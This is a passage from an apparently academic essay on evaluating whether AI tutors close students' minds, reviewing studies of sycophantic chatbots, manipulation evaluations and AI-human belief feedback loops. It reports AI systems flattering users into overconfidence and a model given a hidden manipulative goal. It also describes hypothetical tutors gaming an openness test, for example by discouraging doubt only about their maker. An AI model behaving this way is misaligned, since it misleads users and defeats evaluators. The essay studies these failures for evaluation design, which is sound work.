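average later belief in h = Σ [p(d given h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)] × p(d) = p(h)

The square brackets contain Bayes' rule. Because the learners name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, p(d) is both how often the group receives d and how likely each learner thought d was, so the two cancel. This leaves p(h) multiplied by the sum of p(d given h), which is 1. This is the martingale property again, so a group misled in this way would pass the martingale test perfectly even though it had learned nothing.

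If the chatbot keeps drawing examples from the rule each learner first named, the 60 learners who named A become almost certain of A, and the 40 who named B become almost certain of B. The average belief in A is still 60%, but 40 learners are now almost certain of the wrong rule if A is true, and 60 are if B is true.

Whether the average stays flat depends on how people choose what to say. If all 100 people named their favourite, A, the average belief in A would rise to 70% after one card, whether A or B were true.

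Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to guess it and rate from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people first guess a narrower rule in this kind of puzzle, such as "even numbers going up by two".

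| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Users of the default chatbot did about as badly as users of the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, and they became surer although 94% of them were wrong. Every sequence the participants saw obeyed the real rule, but they rarely saw one that their guess ruled out.

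Random examples worked better than contradictions, though the theory doesn't predict which should be more effective. A sequence such as 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two" but still fits "going up in equal steps", so a person could swap one wrong guess for another. A random sequence would usually refute both.

The large fall in confidence in the random group was mostly appropriate, since 70% of them still had the wrong rule. But it doesn't show that they were well calibrated, because Batista and Griffiths report changes in confidence without comparing final confidence with accuracy. Dropout was also uneven. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If that 16.1% had all failed to find the rule, the random group's success rate would still have been about 25%. A bigger worry is that the puzzle took about five minutes and nobody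 cared about the answer. People might hold on to a political or religious belief for reasons unrelated to sampling.

A closing tutor could use the same method with its own theory in place of the student's guess. It might describe ten real findings that an asteroid impact explains and leave out every finding that would be more likely if volcanoes had done the damage. As with the challenges, experts would have to check each sentence and also judge the examples as a whole.

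### Flattery and certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a GPT-4o chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned them, or one without special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment extended this to abortion, immigration and healthcare. Flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. People also thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

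The third experiment compared flattering chatbots that supplied facts on one side of the issue with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts drove the changes in certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the chat. This fits Batista and Griffiths's account, in which the harm comes from the choice of evidence rather than from praise. It also suggests that a warm manner is a minor concern in a trial of tutors. Both tutors can be equally friendly, and researchers should focus on which facts each one leaves out.

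A smaller study gives weaker support. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Average confidence rose by 0.38 on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ reliably between versions. However, confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% for the model without special instructions. It fell in 7.0% and 9.7% of discussions with the two flattering versions, so drops in confidence did not become steadily rarer as flattery increased. The differences may be faint partly because the model was already agreeable without special instructions. On one standard test it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a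 neutral model.

The same influence seems to extend to personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, flattering replies left users more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

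### Confidence after the AI has gone

Maier and colleagues tested what people could do alone after learning from an AI, which none of the studies above did. Their experiment was on deskilling, the loss of a skill through leaving the work to a machine. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems. One group worked alone, and four groups could ask an AI for hints or the full answer. Two of those four groups also got a short note after each problem about how they had used the AI and what that meant for their practice. Everyone then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve, tried them without AI, and rated their confidence in each answer.

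The notes reduced how often people asked for full answers and improved their unaided scores, but did not detectably improve their self-knowledge. All five groups underestimated themselves, by 0.5 to 0.9 of a problem on average. Their average AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.76, and neither measure differed reliably between groups.

This null result is weaker evidence than the study's size suggests. AUC can be calculated only for people with at least one right and one wrong answer, which rules out 303 of the 704 participants, and six problems give a very coarse score for the rest. People who practised with the AI and no notes had an AUC 0.05 lower than those who practised alone, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.04, so the study could have missed a fairly large loss of sensitivity. The same AI users also underestimated their performance by 0.4 of a problem less than those without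 AI. That difference would be barely significant if it were the only comparison, but five groups make ten comparisons, and one difference of that size among ten is unremarkable.

The missing AUCs could also make a comparison of tutors misleading. If one tutor teaches better, more of its students get everything right and drop out of the calculation, which creates the selection trap again. A longer test with some very hard questions would keep nearly all students in the calculation.

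*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) followed engineering students at the University of Tehran through a four-week statistics course. One group practised without AI, one used a chatbot freely, and one used the same chatbot after training in how to ask for reasoning and hints. All groups took the tests without AI. By the fourth topic, students who had no AI rated their understanding an average of 17 points above their quiz scores, free users rated it 14 points below, and trained users were 1 point off. The trained group's result is only tentative evidence for guided use because it is an average over 12 people. The analysis covers 37 of the 57 students who enrolled. Assignment was not random, and the researchers moved four students between the AI groups according to how they had actually used the chatbot. To compare ratings with quiz scores, the researchers multiplied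 students' 1-to-10 ratings of their understanding by ten, but a student who gives herself a 7 hasn't necessarily predicted a mark of 70%.

| Study | AI present while people answered? | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Yes | Their total score | Too high by 3.5 out of 20 |
| Batista and Griffiths | Yes, choosing the examples | The chance that their guess was right | Rose with the default chatbot, though 94% were wrong |
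| Maier and colleagues | No | Their coming score | Too low by 0.5 to 0.9 out of 6 |
| Amanlou and colleagues | No | Their understanding | Too high or too low, depending on the group |

The presence of the AI may explain the contrast between the logic problems and the fractions better than difficulty does, since people got about 65% right in both studies. People who had ChatGPT open during the logic problems could mistake its fluency for their own understanding, which people who faced the fractions alone could not do. Feedback probably mattered too. Maier and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after each of ten practice problems, so people could learn how good they were. People guessing Wason's rule were never told whether they were right and had only the chatbot's sequences to judge by. An AI therefore seems most likely to inflate confidence when it supplies both the answers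 and the only evidence that they are correct. This is a guess from comparing different tasks, because no single experiment has varied these features one at a time.

### Judging new claims alone

A person's beliefs are open to revision only if she is both willing and able to reassess them. A student may be willing to reconsider the asteroid theory but unable to tell a good study from a bad one without asking an AI. If she asks the closing tutor, it will tell her that only cranks question the theory, and she still won't be able to reassess it.

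The month-long news experiment by Rani and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether talking to an AI builds unaided judgement. Participants' unaided accuracy on new items fell by 15.3%. In the AI-assisted part, participants first judged a headline and picture, and then an AI with web search argued with them if they were wrong and supported them if they were right, for up to nine rounds. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average with this help. That is unsurprising, because the researchers had already removed the six items the AI misjudged, so anyone who always followed it would have been right every time.

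The study can't establish that the AI eroded participants' judgement, even though their unaided accuracy fell. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before the AI replied, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly. If they had lost a skill, that accuracy should have fallen too. Perhaps they were tired after a long conversation, or made less effort on the items that followed it. All 67 participants talked to the AI, so there is no control group to show how far accuracy would have fallen anyway over a month of similar tasks. Each person judged only four new items after each set of conversations, or about 268 judgements per session, so the difference between two sessions has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way.

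The safer finding is that a month of well-supported corrections did not detectably teach people to spot fakes. An AI can improve many of its users' individual beliefs without making them better at judging new claims.

A trial of tutors could measure this at the delayed test by giving students 20 short claims, half of them true, on subjects neither tutor covered, with the evidence for each. Students would rate each claim from 0 to 100 without help. Their discernment score would be the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones. If the open tutor's students average 65 for true claims and 40 for false ones, they score 25. If the closing tutor's students average 75 and 65, they score only 10, even though they rated the true claims higher than the open tutor's students did. Someone who believes or rejects every claim equally scores 0. Comparing each group's score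 with the control group's would show whether either tutor had improved or harmed judgement.

### Dogmatic and perfectly calibrated

People can be well calibrated and still be closed-minded. Suppose both tutors teach 20 true facts about dinosaurs, and all their students learn them. The closing tutor's students are 99% sure of every fact, and the open tutor's students are 90% sure. The closing tutor's students have a Brier score of 0.0001, and the open tutor's students have 0.01, which is a hundred times worse. The first group is also closer to perfect calibration. AUC can't be calculated for either group because no answers are wrong. If the closing tutor's students would dismiss any evidence against these facts, we couldn't tell from their confidence scores.

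If four of the 20 facts are false and the students believe all 20 as confidently as before, the scores change to 0.196 for the closing tutor's students and 0.170 for the open tutor's. Both groups are overconfident, the closing tutor's students by 19 points and the open tutor's by 10. Including some false claims therefore stops the test from rewarding certainty alone. It also matches real use, since AI tutors make errors, and a student who is equally sure of everything can't guess which claims are wrong.

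Overconfidence is different from closure, because calibration is how well a person's confidence matches her accuracy, while openness is how readily she revises a belief when given evidence against it. Someone who is 99% sure that goldfish forget everything within seconds may drop the belief at once when she reads about fish that remembered a task for months. Another person might be 70% sure, get 70% of such questions right, and stay at 70% whatever she reads. A study can distinguish overconfidence from closure only by challenging the belief and recording whether it changes.

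### Opinions without an answer key

Many of the beliefs that worry critics of indoctrination can't be marked right or wrong, such as beliefs about whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Researchers can't use accuracy, the Brier score or AUC for these beliefs, but they can still measure how certain people are and how that certainty changes.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 participants to rate factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading an AI's response. The slider could not rest at 50%, so everyone had to take a side. The researchers recorded separately whether people switched sides and how far their conviction moved towards the AI's position. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses moved people's conviction but made fewer of them switch sides,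 so counting only switches would have understated the effect of these responses. People moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misread which side it was on. Asking them which side the AI took, as Wu and colleagues did, lets researchers distinguish misreading from defiance.

Good arguments should make people more certain, so researchers can learn little from a rise in certainty unless they know how much the lesson should have changed people's confidence. If a tutor presents evidence that independent experts consider evenly balanced, confidence should change little under Bayes' rule. Students whose confidence rises from 60 to 85 after such a lesson have responded to something other than the evidence, such as the tutor's tone or the order in which it presented the arguments.

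Researchers can detect overconfidence about a disputed factual claim, such as that a particular school's phone ban raised its exam results, without knowing whether the claim is true. They randomly assign half the students to a tutor that argues for the claim and half to one that argues against it. If both halves end up 85% sure of the side they were taught, half of the students must be wrong, so the group is 85% confident but only 50% accurate, which makes it overconfident by 35 points. Each student may have reasoned well from the evidence she saw, and the fault may lie in how that evidence was selected, as in Batista and Griffiths's model. The method doesn't work for pure questions of value, where there may be no fact for half the students to be wrong about.

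A fall in certainty is just as ambiguous. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-focused chatbot may have prompted people to notice weak points in their views, or it may have unsettled them by disagreeing. Presenting one strong and one weak objection to people whose certainty fell would help tell these explanations apart.

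## Combining the measures to tell open tutors from closing ones

Follow-ups, challenges, questionnaires and confidence ratings can give conflicting results for the same tutor. Researchers who use all of these measures need to know which result should count most, and they can learn this from an example in which we already know what each tutor does.

### Four imaginary tutors

In this invented example, four AI tutors each teach that banning phones in schools improves learning. Each raises its students' average belief from 50% to 85%, where it remains two weeks later. Each student then reads one of two articles, chosen at random. The strong article reports a trial in 60 schools that found no benefit from a ban, and it has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1/5. The uninformative article quotes a complaint about phone bans from a head teacher who would have complained whether or not bans work, so its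 LR is 1. By Bayes' rule, a belief of 85% should fall to 53% after the strong article and stay the same after the uninformative one.

| Tutor | Belief after the strong article | Belief after the uninformative article | Difference (points) | Update coefficient (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 55 | 84 | 29 | 0.95 |
| Closing | 83 | 85 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Credulity-producing | 50 | 52 | 2 | 1.08 |
| Covering | 84 | 85 | 1 | 0.05 |

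The fourth tutor gets its name because its lesson had already covered the 60-school trial.

The last column uses only the strong article. The open tutor's students went from log-odds of 1.73 to 0.20, a fall of 1.53. The correct fall under Bayes' rule was 1.61, so b is 1.53 ÷ 1.61 = 0.95. The credulity-producing tutor scores about as well on b, but its students also dropped 33 points after reading the uninformative article, a complaint that gave them no reason to change their minds.

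The difference between the two ratings is 2 points for both the closing tutor and the credulity-producing one, so subtracting one rating from the other can't distinguish these tutors. Students who ignore every article and students who give way to every article both treat strong and worthless evidence alike. Calculating b from the gap between two randomly assigned challenges has the same weakness. It gives 0.91 for the open tutor, 0.09 for the closing tutor and 0.05 for the credulity-producing one. Researchers have to look at the ratings themselves, which are 83 and 85 for the closing tutor, whose students ignored every article, and 50 and 52 for the credulity-producing one, whose students gave way to every article.

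### Which tutors each measure can separate

The next table compares the tutors in pairs. Its last column assumes that students read a further challenge, with new evidence that no tutor had mentioned and that also has an LR of 1/5. The covering tutor's students fall to 56, and the other groups respond as they did to the first strong article.

| Tutors compared | Persistence | Questionnaire | Calibration | Strong and uninformative articles | New strong evidence |
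|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closing | No | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open and credulity-producing | Perhaps | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open and covering | No | No | No | Yes, but misleadingly | No, and rightly |
| Closing and credulity-producing | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closing and covering | No | Perhaps | No | No | Yes |
| Credulity-producing and covering | Perhaps | No | No | Yes | No |

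Persistence does not distinguish between these tutors at two weeks, because every group still averages 85. Over several months, credulous students would probably meet a few objections in ordinary life and abandon the belief, which is why three entries are marked "perhaps".

A questionnaire might identify the closing tutor, unless its students had learned to praise open-mindedness in general. Credulous students could also score as high as the open tutor's students.

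For calibration, suppose each tutor also taught 20 claims, 17 of them true, and left its students 85% sure of every one. All four groups would be perfectly calibrated. Asking students to judge new claims without help could identify the credulous group, but it wouldn't distinguish the other three from one another.

Together, the uninformative article and the new strong evidence distinguish every pair of tutors that differs in openness. They also correctly group the open and covering tutors together. Researchers should therefore judge openness by these two challenges and use the other measures to describe how long the effect lasts, whether it extends to students' general attitudes, and whether it leaves them overconfident.

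Averaging all four measures into one score would be a mistake. A closing tutor that scored 1.5 standard deviations below the norm on the challenge and 0.5 above it on each of the other three would average 0 and look normal.

### When the lesson has already covered the objection

On b alone, the covering tutor looks worse than the closing one, even though its students reasoned correctly. Suppose the covering tutor's evidence for phone bans had a combined LR of 28.3, enough to take a student from 50% to 97%. The tutor then described the 60-school trial, whose LR of 1/5 brought her down to 85%. When she reads about the same trial two weeks later, she learns nothing new, so the article's LR for her is 1 and she should stay at 85%. A researcher who expects her to fall to 53% is counting the trial twice.

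The new evidence corrects this. It might be an article about a country that banned phones one region at a time and saw no change in exam results. Researchers should give this article to a separate group, so that having resisted the first article can't affect the result. The covering tutor's students fall to 56, which gives a b of 0.93, while the closing tutor's students stay at 83.

A tutor can also mention an objection without giving the evidence for it. Begby (2021) argues in *Evidential Preemption* that statements of the form "others will tell you q, but I say p" can make it rational for listeners to discount the objection when they later hear it. Someone with good reason to trust a speaker about p usually also has good reason to trust the speaker's view of the total evidence on p, which presumably includes q. The warning also makes the objection unsurprising, and expected evidence tends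 to change our beliefs less.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning alone gives no reason to discount later disagreement. Suppose a stranger says that the US Supreme Court was wrong to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, and adds that others will disagree. If a second stranger does disagree, it would be absurd to ignore him just because the first one predicted it. If a professor of constitutional law gave the same warning, a listener might be justified in ignoring customers in a bar who disagreed, but not another professor of equal standing. In Butzer's view, the justification for discounting one source comes from prior evidence that the other is better.

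Butzer's argument is more convincing here, at least for objections that report evidence. If a tutor says that critics will cite studies finding no benefit from phone bans, a student who believes that these studies exist and are sound should lower her rating at once. She could then reasonably keep that lower rating when she reads one of them. But if her rating changes neither after the warning nor after she reads the study, she has not taken the study into account. Asking for a rating just before and just after the tutor raises an objection would show which happened.

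Butzer's two professors suggest another check. Researchers could tell some students that a blogger wrote an article, and tell others that the author is an expert whose record on the subject is as good as the tutor's. The article would have to be accurate, and the debriefing should reveal that the author was invented. If students discount the article only when it is attributed to the blogger, they are weighing sources, but if they discount it under both names, they are probably relying on the tutor's warning.

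In two experiments with 3,208 people in total, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning with no counterargument reduced later attitude and belief change by 45.9% (interval 33.4% to 58.4%). A similar reduction would take the open tutor's b from 0.95 to about 0.5. These warnings concerned persuasion by AI, so the figure may not apply to a tutor's warning about human critics. Still, the result shows that covering an objection in a sentence could have a large effect without teaching students anything about the objection.

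The new evidence also helps distinguish honest coverage from a blanket warning. A tutor that discusses one trial fairly prepares students for that trial, but they should still respond to a different one, whereas students warned that critics will always find some study are prepared to dismiss everything, including evidence the tutor has never seen.

### Testing the battery on a tutor built to close minds

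No published trial appears to have used all four kinds of measure after people learned from an AI. Mahjabin and Baten, for example, used only a questionnaire and a follow-up.

The John Templeton Foundation, an American charity, has funded two relevant projects, but neither project's page reports results. One uses structured conversations with an AI that presents strong arguments to observe when people change their minds and whether they become more open-minded afterwards. The other, which Duke University and the US government also support, plans randomised trials on how AI agents in online discussions affect open-mindedness.

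Nobody therefore knows how often the battery would give the wrong answer. Researchers could find out by building a tutor to teach students to scorn doubt, running the trial without telling the analysts which tutor is which, and seeing whether they identify it. If they can't, a trial that finds no problem with a commercial tutor would be little evidence that the tutor leaves students' beliefs open to revision.

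Google DeepMind has used a similar approach to study manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Others talked to a version with the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The conversations concerned public policy, investments or food supplements.

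Another language model then checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to use them and in 8.8% of responses from the model without those instructions. The instructions worked, but most responses from the instructed model still contained none of the tactics. A tutor instructed to scorn doubt may also do so only occasionally, so researchers should check its transcripts before concluding that the battery failed to detect the scorn.

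A tutor that insults every doubter would be too easy for the battery to detect. Researchers should also build milder versions, such as one that disparages critics once in a lesson, and find the weakest version that the battery can still detect. They also need known examples of the other types, because a battery that misclassifies covering tutors as closing ones would discourage developers from building tutors that discuss objections.

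Suppose researchers test 20 closing tutors and 20 open ones. They detect 18 of the closing tutors and wrongly flag one of the open ones, for a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. With so few tutors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 32%, and the interval for the false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 25%. At 784 students per tutor, the study would need more than 31,000 people. An easier way to study false alarms is to give the same open tutor to two randomly chosen groups, repeat this many times, and count how often the analysis finds a difference. This measures only the errors due to chance, so researchers still wouldn't know how often the battery gives the wrong result for an unusual tutor.

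Even low error rates can produce many false alarms if closing tutors are rare. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tutors on the market close minds. At the rates above, the battery would flag 90 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so a third of the flags would be wrong. Testing all 135 again with new students would leave 81 closing tutors and about 2 wrongly flagged ones, provided that the errors in the two rounds were unrelated. If the false alarms came from a flaw in the test, such as an objection that many lessons already cover, the battery would wrongly flag the same tutors both times.

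Researchers also can't assume that error rates from one country hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the United Kingdom and the United States in 24 pairwise tests of how the AI affected beliefs and behaviour, and found significant differences in 22.

### What transcripts can add

Checking transcripts for content that insulates a belief from doubt costs much less than a trial, and researchers can do it before any student uses the tutor. But transcripts alone can't show whether a tutor makes students less open to revising their beliefs. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy experiments, one version of the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other, but the two did not differ detectably in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Across the whole study, the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict their effect.

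People also find it hard to agree on what closed-minded language looks like. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators labeled political posts on Reddit. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.67 for language that treats political opponents as evil or as a threat, 0.36 for condescension and only 0.22 for "close-minded absolutism", meaning strong claims that ignore other views. People checking tutor transcripts will probably agree more on whether a tutor attacks people who doubt than on whether it sounds too certain.

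After the annotators had settled their disagreements, GPT-4.1 classified the same posts and labelled about 40% of the arrogant ones as neutral. Errors like these make tutors look more alike than they are. Suppose an automatic checker catches 60% of scornful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 20% of a closing tutor's messages are scornful, the checker flags 0.6 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 16%. It also flags 5% of messages from a tutor that is never scornful, so the measured gap is 11 percentage points when the true gap is 20. Researchers who have measured the checker's error rates can reverse the calculation to estimate the true gap.

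Checkers should score each exchange separately, because a single sneer in an otherwise friendly lesson is easy to miss when the whole lesson gets one score. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI systems. On three measures of student behaviour, GPT-5's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.72 when it judged one exchange at a time, compared with 0.46 to 0.49 when it judged whole conversations.

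One of their measures would be easy to adapt. It gives students 1 point for demanding the answer after a tutor's hint, half a point for ignoring the hint and none for engaging with it, then divides the total by the number of hints. Researchers could score a tutor's responses to students' doubts in the same way, with 1 point for disparaging a doubt, half a point for ignoring it and none for answering it fairly. If students raise 40 doubts, and the tutor disparages 22, ignores 6 and answers 12 fairly, its score is (22 + 3) ÷ 40, or about 0.63. Dividing by the number of doubts matters because a tutor has fewer chances to be scornful when its students raise fewer doubts.

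Researchers could have a program play a student and raise the same objections with each tutor, so that every tutor faces some doubts. They also need transcripts from ordinary use, because Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated people than with real ones. Kobler and colleagues found that when AI tools were optional, students mostly used them around deadlines, with 59% of a semester's interactions falling in a single exam week. When the tools were part of a course, students often pasted in assignment questions to get solutions. A tutor that discusses objections well in a 15-minute trial may never mention them to a student who only wants an answer.

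### Autonomy beyond evidence

Someone could accept that the battery measures responsiveness to evidence but deny that this is what we should care about. Suppose a tutor makes students feel guilty whenever they hesitate to read a critic's article. They read it, weigh it well and end up with a b close to 1. The tutor has manipulated the students into keeping their beliefs open. Akbulut and colleagues call this kind of wrong "process harm", because manipulation bypasses a person's own reasoning whatever the outcome. Another tutor might choose every question its students consider. The students could respond perfectly to the evidence it gave them and never learn to choose questions for themselves.

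These tutors wrong their students, but neither indoctrinates them according to the outcome test. A good result on the battery means only that a tutor hasn't closed minds, so schools would be wrong to treat it as a certificate of good teaching. Other evidence can show some of what the battery misses. Transcripts can reveal the appeals to guilt, and letting students choose which headline to read can suggest whether they look for the other side on their own.

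Some commitments, such as loyalty to a friend or a decision to live by a religious tradition, also don't depend mainly on evidence. Someone can hold these autonomously without being ready to revise them after each new study. The battery should therefore use claims for which independent experts can judge the strength of the evidence. This means it can't measure much about tutors that teach religion or ethics, where accusations of indoctrination are most common.

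### Training to the test

If schools start to demand good scores for openness, developers will try to produce them. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. This can happen without any dishonesty, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows for language models that repeatedly revise themselves. If every proposed revision makes a model slightly worse, the developer may still adopt the best-scoring one whenever it seems to beat the current version. Because the highest score partly reflects luck, each adopted revision then appears to be an improvement while true performance steadily falls.

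Suppose every revision of a tutor lowers its students' b by 0.02, and each measured change has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer who tries ten revisions has a 99.6% chance of seeing at least one apparent improvement, and the best will appear to raise b by about 0.13 on average. If the developer adopts the best-looking revision and repeats this process for ten rounds, the true b will fall by about 0.2, from 0.95 to 0.75, while the developer reports progress almost every time. Testing a hundred times as many students would reduce the standard deviation of the error to 0.01 and the chance of adopting a harmful revision to about 21% per round. It would be easier to measure the chosen version again with new students before releasing it.

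Developers could also exploit the test on purpose. A tutor might encourage doubt about dinosaurs and phone bans, which are known test topics, but discourage doubt about the company that made it. It might also teach students to lower their ratings by 30 points whenever a magazine article mentions a large trial. Independent testers can make this harder by keeping their topics secret, changing them every time and varying the form of the evidence. They should also test the version the public uses, without telling the developer when.

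Training a tutor to the test isn't a problem if its students learn to respond to strong evidence and ignore worthless evidence, on unannounced topics and weeks after the lesson, because that is what the test is meant to encourage. The danger comes from measures that a tutor can improve without changing how students treat evidence, and questionnaires are the easiest of these to exploit.

### Effects on whole populations

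A tutor could pass every individual test and still contribute to a population that settles on a false belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how this might happen. Language models learn what people believe from their writing and feedback, repeat those beliefs to millions of users, and then learn from the users again. If people take the AI's answer as independent confirmation, they mistake their own opinions for new evidence.

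Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person regularly makes a noisy but unbiased measurement of it. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, giving each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and announces the result. Each person then adds that result to her own evidence with a weight of λ₂. Everyone combines information by Bayes' rule, but the people wrongly assume that the AI's answer is independent of what they told it.

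One person's measurement therefore goes to the AI with a weight of λ₁ and returns to each of the N − 1 people with a weight of λ₁λ₂. Its total weight in the group after one round trip is:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, recycled evidence shrinks on each round trip, new measurements outweigh it, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the number is above 1, the group will almost certainly not converge on the truth, because recycled evidence grows faster than new measurements accumulate. For example, if an AI gives each of 100 people a weight of 0.2 and each person gives the AI a weight of 0.1, the number is 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2, so the weight of old evidence doubles with every round trip. In their simulations with a value of 1.1, the group became confident of a false value every time.

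Qiu and colleagues point out that people and AI systems may give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so a large population may not reach the threshold as easily as it seems. People also check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than their users. How much these factors counteract the feedback loop is an open question.

Testing individuals could miss this failure because each person makes the same mistake as the researcher who expects the covering tutor's students to count one trial twice. Given how sure each person has become, she responds to a new measurement as Bayes' rule prescribes, so her b could be close to 1. The only sign of trouble would be that she is far more certain than the evidence warrants.

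Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models in place of people. In each run, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano started with different opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could see all their opinions and sent back a summary. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the scale. But simulated people may be more inclined than real ones to follow the crowd, since *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found herding in groups of language models. The simulation also didn't give the copies any new evidence after they converged, so it doesn't show whether their agreement would resist correction.

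The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

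Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why variety dropped when versions changed. Variety of concepts is also an indirect measure of openness. People may write about fewer subjects because they have found what a chatbot is useful for, and students who learn that the Earth is round will hold less varied beliefs without becoming less willing to revise them.

Other studies suggest that the outcome depends on the setting. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI kept more of it. It also cites another experiment with preliminary signs that mixed groups ended up less polarised. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that closer interaction and more varied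 AI agents helped preserve diversity in creative work. In the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), AI had more influence on like-minded groups than on groups with mixed views.

Openness may also spread between people. After adjusting for author, topic and other factors, D'Alonzo and colleagues found that a comment had about 46% higher odds of being intellectually humble if it appeared in one of Reddit's humbler political forums. This is only a correlation, but if scorn for doubt spreads the same way, a closing tutor could affect classmates who have never used it.

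To detect such effects, researchers could assign whole classes to a tutor instead of individual students, and challenge the beliefs of everyone in the class, including those who never used the tutor. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information than an unrelated student would. With 25 students per class and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many people, or about 1,725 per tutor instead of 784. It would need to run for at least a term to give students time to influence one another. This design could measure only how a tutor's effects spread within a class. To study the loop through an AI's own training, researchers would have to compare versions of a model that learn from their users with versions that don't, which only the companies that train the models can easily arrange.
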